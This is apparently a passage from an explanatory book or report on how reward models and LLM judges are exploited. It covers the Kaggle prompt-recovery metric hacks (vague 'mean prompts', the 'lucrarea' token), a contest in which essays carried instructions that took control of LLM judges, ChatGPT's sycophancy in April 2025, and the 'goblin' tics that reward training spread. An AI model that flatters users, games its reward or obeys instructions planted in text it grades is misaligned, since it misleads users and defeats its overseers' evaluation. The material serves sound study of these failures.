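Measurements from 2026 conflict on whether LLM judges still favour length. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others that were among the best available in April 2026. On MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which is practically zero. They present this as a sharp contrast with the findings of 2023, but limit the claim to the single set of instructions they gave the judges.

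*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 counterfactual pairs, in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 had the strongest preference for length, at +0.44, followed closely by Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.40. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, GPT-4o was close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers.

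All five of these judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so the conflict can't be due to newer models being better. Llama 3.3 had a correlation of 0.001 in one study and strongly preferred longer answers in the other. The most likely reason is that the studies used different kinds of pairs. A judge can usually decide between ordinary answers on their content, but when the content is the same, it may choose by length. This matters most when the judge's verdicts are used to train another model, because padding an answer is easier than improving it. Nobody has yet published this kind of test for the judges of late 2026.

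Layout had a larger effect than length. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This seems to conflict with *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, in which people liked lists about as much as reward models did. Two people and 30 pairs are not enough to overturn that result, but they are a reason not to assume that judges simply inherited their preference for lists from people.

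The voting sites now build some of these lessons into their rankings. Arena still publishes a ranking with style control, and its staff updated the table by hand after andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync* pointed out that a model was missing. Arena also reports the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking whose method includes style control.

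That range matters more as the leading models' scores get closer. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 led the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, with 1527 and 1520 points. A seven-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth, so slightly longer or friendlier answers could easily change the order.

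## Kaggle contests scored by learned models (2024 and 2025)

Developers who wanted a high place in Chatbot Arena had to guess what voters would like, but entrants in LLM Prompt Recovery knew how they would be scored. Kaggle, a Google-owned website for machine learning contests, ran the contest in early 2024. It lasted about seven weeks and drew more than 2,000 teams, any of which could download the learned evaluator and test it themselves. Several of the most successful teams studied the evaluator at least as closely as the task.

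### Guessing a hidden instruction

The organisers took about 1,300 texts and had Gemma, a Google language model, rewrite each one according to a short instruction, such as to turn it into a sea shanty. Entrants' programs received the original and the rewritten text and had to guess the instruction. *Business Understanding*, part of the notes of an entrant called ironbar, describes the scoring. A model called sentence-t5-base turned the guess and the real instruction into embeddings, much as CLIP does with captions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings, the guess earned

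$$\text{score} = (\cos\theta)^3$$

and a team's result was its average over all the texts. Embeddings tend to give generous similarities to wrong answers, and the organisers cubed the cosine to counteract this. A similarity of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.73, while 0.7 becomes 0.34.

The measure had sensible motives behind it. Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, points out that demanding an exact match would reject correct paraphrases, and that counting shared letters or words penalises synonyms. But Yüksel, who finished 11th, also gives the scores of various guesses when the real instruction is "Convert this text into a sea shanty":

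| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.97 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.90 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.64 |
| Make this text better. | 0.62 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.61 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.59 |

Entrants who worked out that the result was a song scored barely higher than those who worked out nothing, and could score lower if they wrote "song lyrics".

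### Why one vague sentence did so well

Kaggle gave entrants only one worked example, so they had to make training data or borrow it from others. In *Solution Summary*, ironbar reports that language models fine-tuned on other people's public data mostly scored around 0.53, and the best scored 0.60. A model fine-tuned on ironbar's own data reached 0.62. Submitting "Improve the text to this." for every item scored 0.60.

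*Iteration 9. Mean prompt optimization* (2024) reports that somebody shared a better sentence on 4 April. It began "Please improve this text using the writing style with maintaining the original meaning", went on to ask for a different tone, and scored 0.63. In CLIST's copy of the results, *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024), the team in 468th place has 0.63 and the team in 1,332nd has 0.61. If the sentence did as well on the final test, submitting it alone would have beaten more than 800 teams.

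A little geometry explains this. Treat each embedding as an arrow of length 1. Suppose an entrant gives the same answer, with embedding $s$, to all $N$ items, and the real instructions have embeddings $p_1$ to $p_N$. The average similarity is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s \cdot p_i = s \cdot \bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the real instructions' embeddings. This is highest when $s$ points in the same direction as $\bar{p}$. Before cubing, then, the best single answer is the one closest to the average instruction, even if it is not the right answer to any item. All the hidden instructions told Gemma to change a text in some way, so a sentence that asks for an unspecified improvement lands near the average. Entrants called such sentences "mean prompts".

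A specific guess, by contrast, is a gamble. As an illustration, suppose the vague sentence has a similarity of 0.857 with every real instruction, so it always earns 0.857³, or 0.63. A specific guess has a similarity of 0.95 when it is right and 0.80 when it is wrong, which earn 0.857 and 0.512 after cubing. If the guess is right with probability $p$, it does better on average only when

$$0.857p + 0.512(1-p) > 0.63$$

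which means being right more than 34% of the time. An entrant whose model identified the instruction in three cases out of ten would have scored higher by switching it off.

Cubing did help the specific guesser a little. Without it, the break-even point in this example would be 38%. If two sets of guesses have the same average similarity, cubing the similarities gives the more variable set a higher average, as ironbar noted in *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024). A larger exponent would have helped more, but even the tenth power would leave the break-even point at about 22%.

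The trained models also struggled for reasons other than the metric. The same notes record a score of 0.81 on practice instructions, far above anything ironbar got from Kaggle, so the hidden instructions were probably harder or of a different kind. The task is also ambiguous, because different instructions can produce the same text. "Rewrite the sentence using a different word choice" can have the same result as an instruction to replace "beautiful" with "cute", yet a program that guesses one when the answer is the other loses marks. *Solution Summary* suggests that the organisers could have used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, to check how readily Gemma produces the rewritten text when given the guessed instruction. Two instructions with the same effect would then earn similar marks, and "improve this text" would score badly if the text had been rewritten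 as a sea shanty, though the scoring would have taken more computation.

The contest asked entrants to recover the instruction behind each rewritten text. Giving the same vague sentence for every item recovers nothing about any particular one, even if the sentence is loosely true of many of the texts. Its high score is therefore much clearer evidence of a fault in the scoring than a judge model's higher scores for long answers, which may contain extra information.

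### Several answers in one

Entrants soon found that they could combine a specific guess with a vague one. *Solution Summary* reports that joining four guesses from the same model into one long answer raised the model's score from 0.62 to 0.64. Adding the 0.63 sentence to the guesses of a group of models raised the group's score from 0.64 to 0.66. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, from a team that scored 0.657, describes appending generic prompts as a way "to game the metric".

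早野 (2024), another entrant, offers a possible explanation in the slides *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*. Sentence-t5-base makes its embedding by averaging a vector for each token, so the embedding of two joined guesses lies roughly between the embeddings of the separate guesses. Joining guesses would then work like averaging several forecasts, where the errors partly cancel. 早野 presents this only as speculation, but it fits the results. It also explains why the trick doesn't help readers who want to know the original instruction, because one good guess would be more useful to them than four guesses and a platitude.

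Punctuation also affected the score. Roschild.Rui (2024), whose team combined the guesses of three models and scored 0.67, found that removing full stops from the joined answer raised the score by about 0.01. Each full stop is a token, so several of them take up part of the average.

### From hand-written sentences to nonsense

At first, people looked for better mean prompts by hand. 早野 tried various instructions, such as asking for a summary or for more persuasive arguments, and found that those starting with "Please improve" tended to do best. Ironbar showed GPT-4 the 0.63 sentence with its score and asked for something better, but none of its roughly eight suggestions scored higher.

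Automated search could test far more candidates. Entrants couldn't send thousands of sentences to Kaggle, but they could run sentence-t5 on their own computers. They lacked only the hidden instructions, which they could approximate from the public scores. When an entrant submits the same sentence for every item, the score measures how close that sentence is, on average, to the hidden instructions. With scores for enough sentences, a team can assemble practice instructions that give roughly the same scores. According to 早野, the team in 12th place built its practice data from the scores of 40 to 90 mean prompts. It then started with the word "Rewrite" and kept adding words that raised the score on that data.

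The team that finished 13th out of 2,175 wrote a program that chained common pairs of words into near-random text at about 10,000 sentences a minute. They discarded about 99.5% of the sentences because they didn't resemble the contest's instructions, then used ChatGPT to turn the rest into readable requests, such as one for wise advice from a grumpy old tree. The team preferred this to asking a chatbot for instructions directly, because chatbots kept using a limited range of words and topics.

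The team then used a genetic algorithm, as Pavlichenko and Ustalov had for image keywords, but did not have to pay human judges. In each round, which took only 80 seconds, the program made about 600 altered copies of each of two to five parent strings, scored them all and picked the next parents. The strings grew to 50 or 60 words before the improvement levelled off, so the team had the program prune them and start growing them again.

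The team submitted the resulting string as its answer to every item. The entry did not use the texts, yet it finished ahead of more than 2,100 teams, many of which had trained language models to read them. Its score fell by only about half a percentage point between the public leaderboard and the final test, so the string did not work only on the items used for the public score.

The team also tried using the texts again. It sorted its practice instructions into 13 groups by topic and evolved a separate string for each. Each string scored 1% to 8% better on its own group and about as much worse on the others. A program that compared the original and rewritten texts picked the right group 40% of the time, compared with 7% by chance, but the team calculated that the program would need to reach 60% for a worthwhile gain.

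Yüksel used a simpler search that went through an answer position by position, tried every token in sentence-t5's vocabulary at each one, and kept whichever gave the highest average similarity to a pool of instructions. After two passes it produced "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which had a higher average similarity than any natural sentence. The formula for the average doesn't require $s$ to come from a meaningful sentence, and a program that can use any token has many more ways to approach $\bar{p}$ than a person writing English. Yüksel thinks a better embedding model might learn to keep gibberish away from the centre, but suspects this would only make such strings harder to find.

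### The word "lucrarea"

The last part of Yüksel's string, "lucrarea", is Romanian for "the work". In a write-up quoted by 早野, the winning team advised adding a short run of odd words, ending with "lucrarea" repeated several times, to a model's guess. They reported a gain of up to 0.05. The silver-medal team that scored 0.657 was 0.059 behind the winners, so this addition alone could account for most of the difference.

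According to the slides, this happens because sentence-t5 puts a special marker at the end of every text and includes it in the average from which it makes the embedding. Adding more copies of the marker to a guess makes it resemble every other text a little more, whatever the two texts mean. In one version of the software, entrants could type the marker directly. Kaggle used another version, which treated the typed characters as ordinary text, so the winners tried strings until they found some whose embedding was close to the marker's.

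*StyleRec* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same explanation. The team built their own collection of rewritten sentences and avoided sentence-t5 partly because it embeds "lucrarea" almost identically to the end marker. They attribute the problem to the version distributed by Hugging Face, whereas 早野 says Kaggle's scoring used the TensorFlow version. Both accounts may also come from the winners' post. Yüksel's result is better evidence that the word itself raised similarity, because the program picked it from the whole vocabulary by score alone. The 13th-place team could not have found the word because they searched only common whole words to save time.

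"Lucrarea" scored well because of where sentence-t5 happened to place the word in its embedding space. Probably nobody who trained the model preferred sentences containing it, whereas the biases of chatbot judges may come from choices people made in the training data.

A newer embedding model, E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, did not make the scoring much more sensible when Liu and colleagues used it with the same cubed similarity. When the real instruction was to use a mother's style, the guess "Please change the sentence by using a son's style" scored 0.95. When it was to use a businessman's style, a guess to make the text more concise and formal scored 0.85, although Liu and colleagues considered it acceptable. The wrong guess benefited from repeating the rest of the instruction word for word.

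Their tests also suggest that vague sentences do not always help much. They searched for a "canonical prompt" close to most of their instructions and used it as a fallback when a model's output looked abnormal. It raised one model's average scores by less than half a point out of 100 and did not change the other's. A fallback matters less when most guesses are already close, and these instructions all followed the same template.

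### A contest to divide LLM judges

In Kaggle's "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All" contest, which ran from 2024 to 2025, the official aim was to mislead the evaluators. Entrants submitted short essays, several LLM judges scored each one, and an essay did well if the judges disagreed about it. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that the organisers wanted to find out whether someone could get an individual judge to give an inflated score far from the consensus. The winning entry scored 30.010 on the contest's own scale.

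Under that scoring rule, entrants had little reason to look for biases that the judges shared. If every judge scores text higher for having headings and bullet points, adding them raises all the scores together and creates no disagreement. A bias that only some judges have could help, such as the preference for longer answers that Soumik found in Llama 3.3 but not in GPT-4o. But such a bias may move a score only slightly, and an entrant needed a large gap between the judges' scores.

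The leading entries contained instructions to the judge, so they exploited its tendency to follow instructions in the text it grades rather than its preferences among essays. The contest therefore produced good evidence that people could take control of LLM judges, but much less about which genuine essays those judges overrate. Maloyan and Namiot recommend using a panel of different models and asking them to compare texts instead of scoring each one separately.

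### What a visible score and a prize changed

Unlike users of image generators, entrants in LLM Prompt Recovery faced the same hidden items and the same formula every time, so they could change a few words and detect small gains in the average score over hundreds of items. *Solution Summary* credits the success of the 0.63 sentence partly to optimisation by 2,000 people making five submissions a day, which would be 10,000 scored trials daily.

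Ironbar put the uncertainty in a public score at about 0.02, as large as many of the improvements people reported. Comparing two entries on the same items removes some of that uncertainty, but a team that keeps its highest-scoring entry is still selecting partly for luck. A second score, hidden until the contest closed, guarded against this but not against faults in the evaluator, because the same sentence-t5 model calculated both scores.

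Competition for places gave people a reason to continue long after an ordinary user would have stopped. Kaggle awards gold medals to roughly the top 1% of a contest, silver to the top 5% and bronze to the top 10%, so raising a score by even 0.01 could justify days of programming. Competitors evolved a 60-word string of nonsense and tried Romanian, which nobody trying to recover a prompt for practical reasons would have done.

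The same rivalry gave teams a reason to keep their best discoveries secret, whereas image prompts on Discord had mostly been public. The 0.63 sentence became public nearly two weeks before the contest ended on 16 April, and others built on it at once. But by 3 April ironbar had already noticed on the leaderboard that some teams were climbing steadily towards 0.70, and could not tell how. ironbar later learned that what had looked like "black magic" was an attack on the embedding model.

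The organisers could have found one of the faults before the contest by scoring a single vague sentence against their own test data. This would have taken minutes and shown that trained models might struggle to beat that sentence. "Lucrarea" was much harder to anticipate, since it is one of about 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and its effect depended on a detail of the software. The winners' explanation was far more useful to the organisers than the 0.05 gain in score, but the contest rewarded only the score, unlike the bounties some companies have since offered for finding bias.

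The organisers also couldn't tell from scores alone which teams had recovered instructions and which had found a way around the task. They needed to read the write-ups or look closely at the answers. Yüksel suggests they could have added a classifier to reject anything that wasn't a valid English sentence. This would have caught the strings of nonsense but not "Improve this text", which is a valid sentence.

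## User complaints that led back to faulty rewards (2025 and 2026)

People who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, never see the reward models that shaped its answers, whereas Kaggle's entrants could download their evaluator and try thousands of sentences on it. Still, ChatGPT users' complaints have twice helped OpenAI find a fault in its rewards. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter almost everyone, and from late 2025 it mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI published an account of the causes each time, so outsiders can compare what users noticed with what the company found.

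### How training magnifies a small preference

A chatbot that learns only to raise its reward may end up exploiting the reward model's errors. For this reason, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the new one, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

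Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new model's answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ to be the same for every answer, and solving for $\pi$ gives

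$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it for themselves, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

Now suppose the reward model adds a bonus of $\delta$ to any answer containing a certain rare word, and answers with and without the word otherwise score alike. In the ratio between the two groups $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

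$$\text{new odds of the word} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\delta/\beta}$$

If a reward model adds a small bonus of 0.2 to answers that contain a certain word, the Bradley-Terry formula gives such an answer a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. A tester would need several hundred comparisons to tell that from a coin toss. But if the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the word by $e^4$, or about 55. A word that appeared in one answer in 1,000 then appears in about one in 19, and daily users will soon tire of it.

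Users can notice a preference that is hard to find by comparing answers in pairs, but they can't tell much about its source. A large bonus with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model has the same effect as a small bonus with a weak penalty. A word may also be common because the original model picked it up from the web. Comparing two versions of a chatbot solves that problem only if nothing else changed between them.

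Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the original model's answers. The original model must already behave that way occasionally, because training multiplies the odds of a behaviour and odds of zero stay at zero. Wang and colleagues found a reward model that favoured three spaces between words, but users haven't complained of chatbots writing this way, perhaps because the original models almost never did.

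Shapira and colleagues also tested the idea on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Picking the best of several answers is simpler than training, but the chatbot that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

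### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the changes to be subtle and didn't announce them in advance. Users soon began sharing screenshots, several of which appear in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* One user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that this was not "wrong". Another said that a vase reminded him of a photographer's work, and ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT provided them. On OpenAI's own forum, a post in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained of "absurd, unearned praise".

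Some of these users were testing the model with invented stories, such as the one about sacrificing three cows for a toaster. Such tests are common. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users described giving ChatGPT weak business ideas to see whether it would object, or presenting their own work as someone else's. Others watched for stock phrases, or put the same question to a rival chatbot or an older version. Users' memories of older versions are not always reliable, though. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as fawning, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's dates.

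OpenAI watched the reaction for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave much more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for such things as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.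 In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself. The amplification formula helps to explain how a modest change in a mixture can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the net bonus is

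$$\delta = 0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.14$$

With equal weights, it is +0.10. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the first mixture cuts the odds of flattery to about a sixteenth of the original model's, while the second multiplies them by about seven. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

Thumbs ratings may have been an especially risky source of reward because the person rating the answer also wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent people. A user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may well know it is wrong.

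Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. None of the tests that could hold up a release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

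Accounts differ on how clearly anyone at OpenAI had identified the problem by then. OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. A New York Times investigation, which appeared in the Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a version known internally as HH. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway.

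Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release model tests. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results are good, and to telling users about small updates as well as large ones. For some releases, it planned an earlier phase in which volunteers could try the model and give feedback.

### Why so many users liked it

The A/B test result reflected a general tendency to rate flattering answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. Those told they were justified rated the answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They were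 also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, since the other group talked to a chatbot instructed to find their behaviour morally unacceptable. A neutral adviser might have done better. Many of the flattered participants apparently took the praise for an honest assessment, which may explain why so few complained. They called the chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other group did. The version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

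The flattery was easier to recognise in a collection of conversations than in a single one, as with the Llama 4 answers that won votes on LMArena. The screenshots showed ChatGPT telling one user after another that they were exceptional, whereas people in the A/B test presumably saw only their own answers. Cheng and colleagues expect people to like flattery less once they recognise it, much as they would stop trusting a friend whose praise turned out to be insincere.

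Some people recognise the flattery and want it anyway. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirmation and valued it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that some users felt bereft when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. They missed the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had restored in April, not the one it had withdrawn, but their reaction shows how attached people can become to a chatbot's manner. Neither angry posts nor thumbs ratings are a fair sample of opinion, because they come only from people who felt strongly enough to write or bothered to press a button.

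The thumbs signal may have measured approval quite accurately. In that case, the fault was in using approval as a sign that an answer was good for the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues found something similar in ordinary preference data, where reward models favoured flattery about as much as people did.

### The goblins

The remedies OpenAI promised in April 2025 included a choice of default personalities for ChatGPT. The company later traced the goblins to the training of one of these personalities, Nerdy. Its system prompt specified a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

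OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by searching for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Because the complaints were about tone, OpenAI might have missed these increases without the researcher's request. It did not find the numbers alarming and did not investigate further at that point.

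Around 10 March 2026, pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reporting that ChatGPT now used the word "goblin" in almost every conversation. Legal matters turned "into legal goblins fast", and exclusions were "hiding" like "little goblins". Another user reported getting a goblin or gremlin every hour. Among the theories in the replies, one was that such metaphors pack a lot of meaning into a single word. Another was that OpenAI had planted the word as a watermark, to make the model's writing recognisable, and had overdone it.

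OpenAI could look at the traffic instead. It found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Response for response, Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

That linked the goblins to the Nerdy style but not yet to its reward, because a prompt asking for playful language might produce goblins even if training had not encouraged them. To check the reward, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets.

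Two answers to the same task differ in many ways, so these were not counterfactual pairs. An answer with a goblin in it may well be more playful throughout. The percentage counts the datasets in which the creatures had an advantage but doesn't measure the size of that advantage. Still, it is direct evidence of what the reward favoured, which reading ChatGPT's answers could not have provided.

The amplification formula gives a rough idea of how small the bonus could have been. A rise of 175% means that the word became 2.75 times as common. For a rare word, frequency and odds are almost the same thing, so

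$$\frac{\delta}{\beta} = \ln 2.75 \approx 1.01$$

The same calculation for "gremlin" gives 0.42. If $\beta$ were 0.05, a goblin bonus of about 0.05 would be enough, and the answer with the goblin would have a 51% chance of winning a direct comparison. These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of OpenAI's actual reward. The 175% figure compares two released models across all of ChatGPT, while the reward applied only to Nerdy. Other changes in GPT-5.1 could also have affected the count.

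### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

A third of the uses of "goblin" came from the 97.5% of responses written without the Nerdy prompt, where no reward had encouraged the word. OpenAI measured how often the model used such words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit the model learned with the prompt had spread to its responses in general.

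Later training probably made this worse. OpenAI reuses some of its models' own answers as examples for further training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Reusing answers also weakens the penalty for drift, which measures only how far the model has moved since the current round of training began. If the model already overuses the word "goblin" at that point, it can keep doing so without penalty. If three rounds each multiplied the odds of the word by 2.75, it would end up about 21 times as common, even though no single round had moved the model very far.

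In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some habits spread beyond the system prompt they were learned under and others don't. They trained two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", each time under one of 15 system prompts, and then checked how often the word appeared under the other prompts. They did the same with three other habits, including sycophancy, for a total of 120 trained models. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under more unusual characters tended not to. The researchers measured how unusual a character was by comparing the model's internal activity under that prompt with its activity under no prompt. The greater the difference before training, the less the habit spread afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

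On this evidence, less of the goblin habit should have spread beyond a personality as distinctive as Nerdy. A second experiment may help explain why it spread as much as it did. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one habit without a system prompt and then on another habit under a character, the second habit spread further than it would have without the first round of training. ChatGPT goes through many stages of training, so earlier ones could have had this effect. But the researchers taught the goblin habit through examples rather than a reward, and their models are far smaller than OpenAI's.

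They also tried a remedy, adding a KL penalty for changing how the model behaves under a reference character. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, reward hacking fell from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the training data for creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Users found the instruction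 within days of GPT-5.5's release. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the resulting talk prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation on 29 April.

### What users could and couldn't establish

OpenAI acted on the flattery in three days and explained it in eight. With the goblins, it took four months from the first count to end Nerdy, and more than five to explain the problem publicly. The flattery was obvious and sometimes dangerous, and it came with a single update that OpenAI could withdraw. The goblin habit grew over several releases, and a single mention of a goblin was harmless, even charming.

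The slower investigation, into the goblins, produced better evidence. OpenAI could name one reward and report how it had scored answers with and without goblins. OpenAI called its explanation of the flattery an "early assessment" and published no figures for how much the thumbs signal favoured flattering answers or how much the other changes contributed.

In both cases users supplied a rough date and a description of the symptom specific enough to search for. They also thought of situations that OpenAI's tests had missed, such as the request for affirmations about hunger. They couldn't say how common the problem was. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many conversations a set of complaints is drawn from, and that people replying in one thread are not independent witnesses. Users often don't know which model they are talking to. In September 2026, for example, the Chinese company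 Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its release with a version that repeated itself less but had the same name.

Without the developer's records, the cause of a model's verbal tic can stay uncertain for years. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward of 21 words that language models overuse in scientific writing, including the notorious "delve". A comparison of models suggested that training on human preferences was partly responsible, but a small experiment with human raters was inconclusive.

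ChatGPT's users might have found out more about the goblins than they did. Pants2 asked readers to search their chat histories for the words and report back, which could have produced a crude survey. Anyone could also have asked ChatGPT the same few hundred questions with Nerdy switched on and then off. A difference of 78 to one would probably have made the link between Nerdy and the goblins clear, but users still couldn't have told whether the goblins came from the reward or from the instruction to be playful.

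## Audits of reward models compared with what users found (2025 and 2026)

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the reward that encouraged them and could compare scores for answers with and without the word. Outside researchers can make the same kind of comparison with published reward models, and several groups audited such models in 2025 and 2026. Unlike ordinary users, they could choose which features to test, build pairs of answers to compare, and see every score. Their results help show which of users' beliefs describe the evaluator itself, and which biases users had little chance of noticing.

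### An automated search

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues automated the kind of search that users collectively do when they copy and vary prompts. They examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that then held first place on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. The whole model family scores well, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even the version with 1.7 billion parameters can beat a 70-billion-parameter model on all but two benchmarks.

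The search needs a measure of how much a reward model favours a feature, such as ending with "Hope this helps!" A language model rewrites answers to add the feature and change as little else as possible, which gives a set of counterfactual pairs. The bias strength is the average difference in reward:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{with}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

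Here $x_i$ is the question in pair $i$, and the two $y_i$ are the answers with and without the feature. A second number, $J$, is the share of pairs in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. The feature is a bias if $R$ is above zero and $J$ is below one half.

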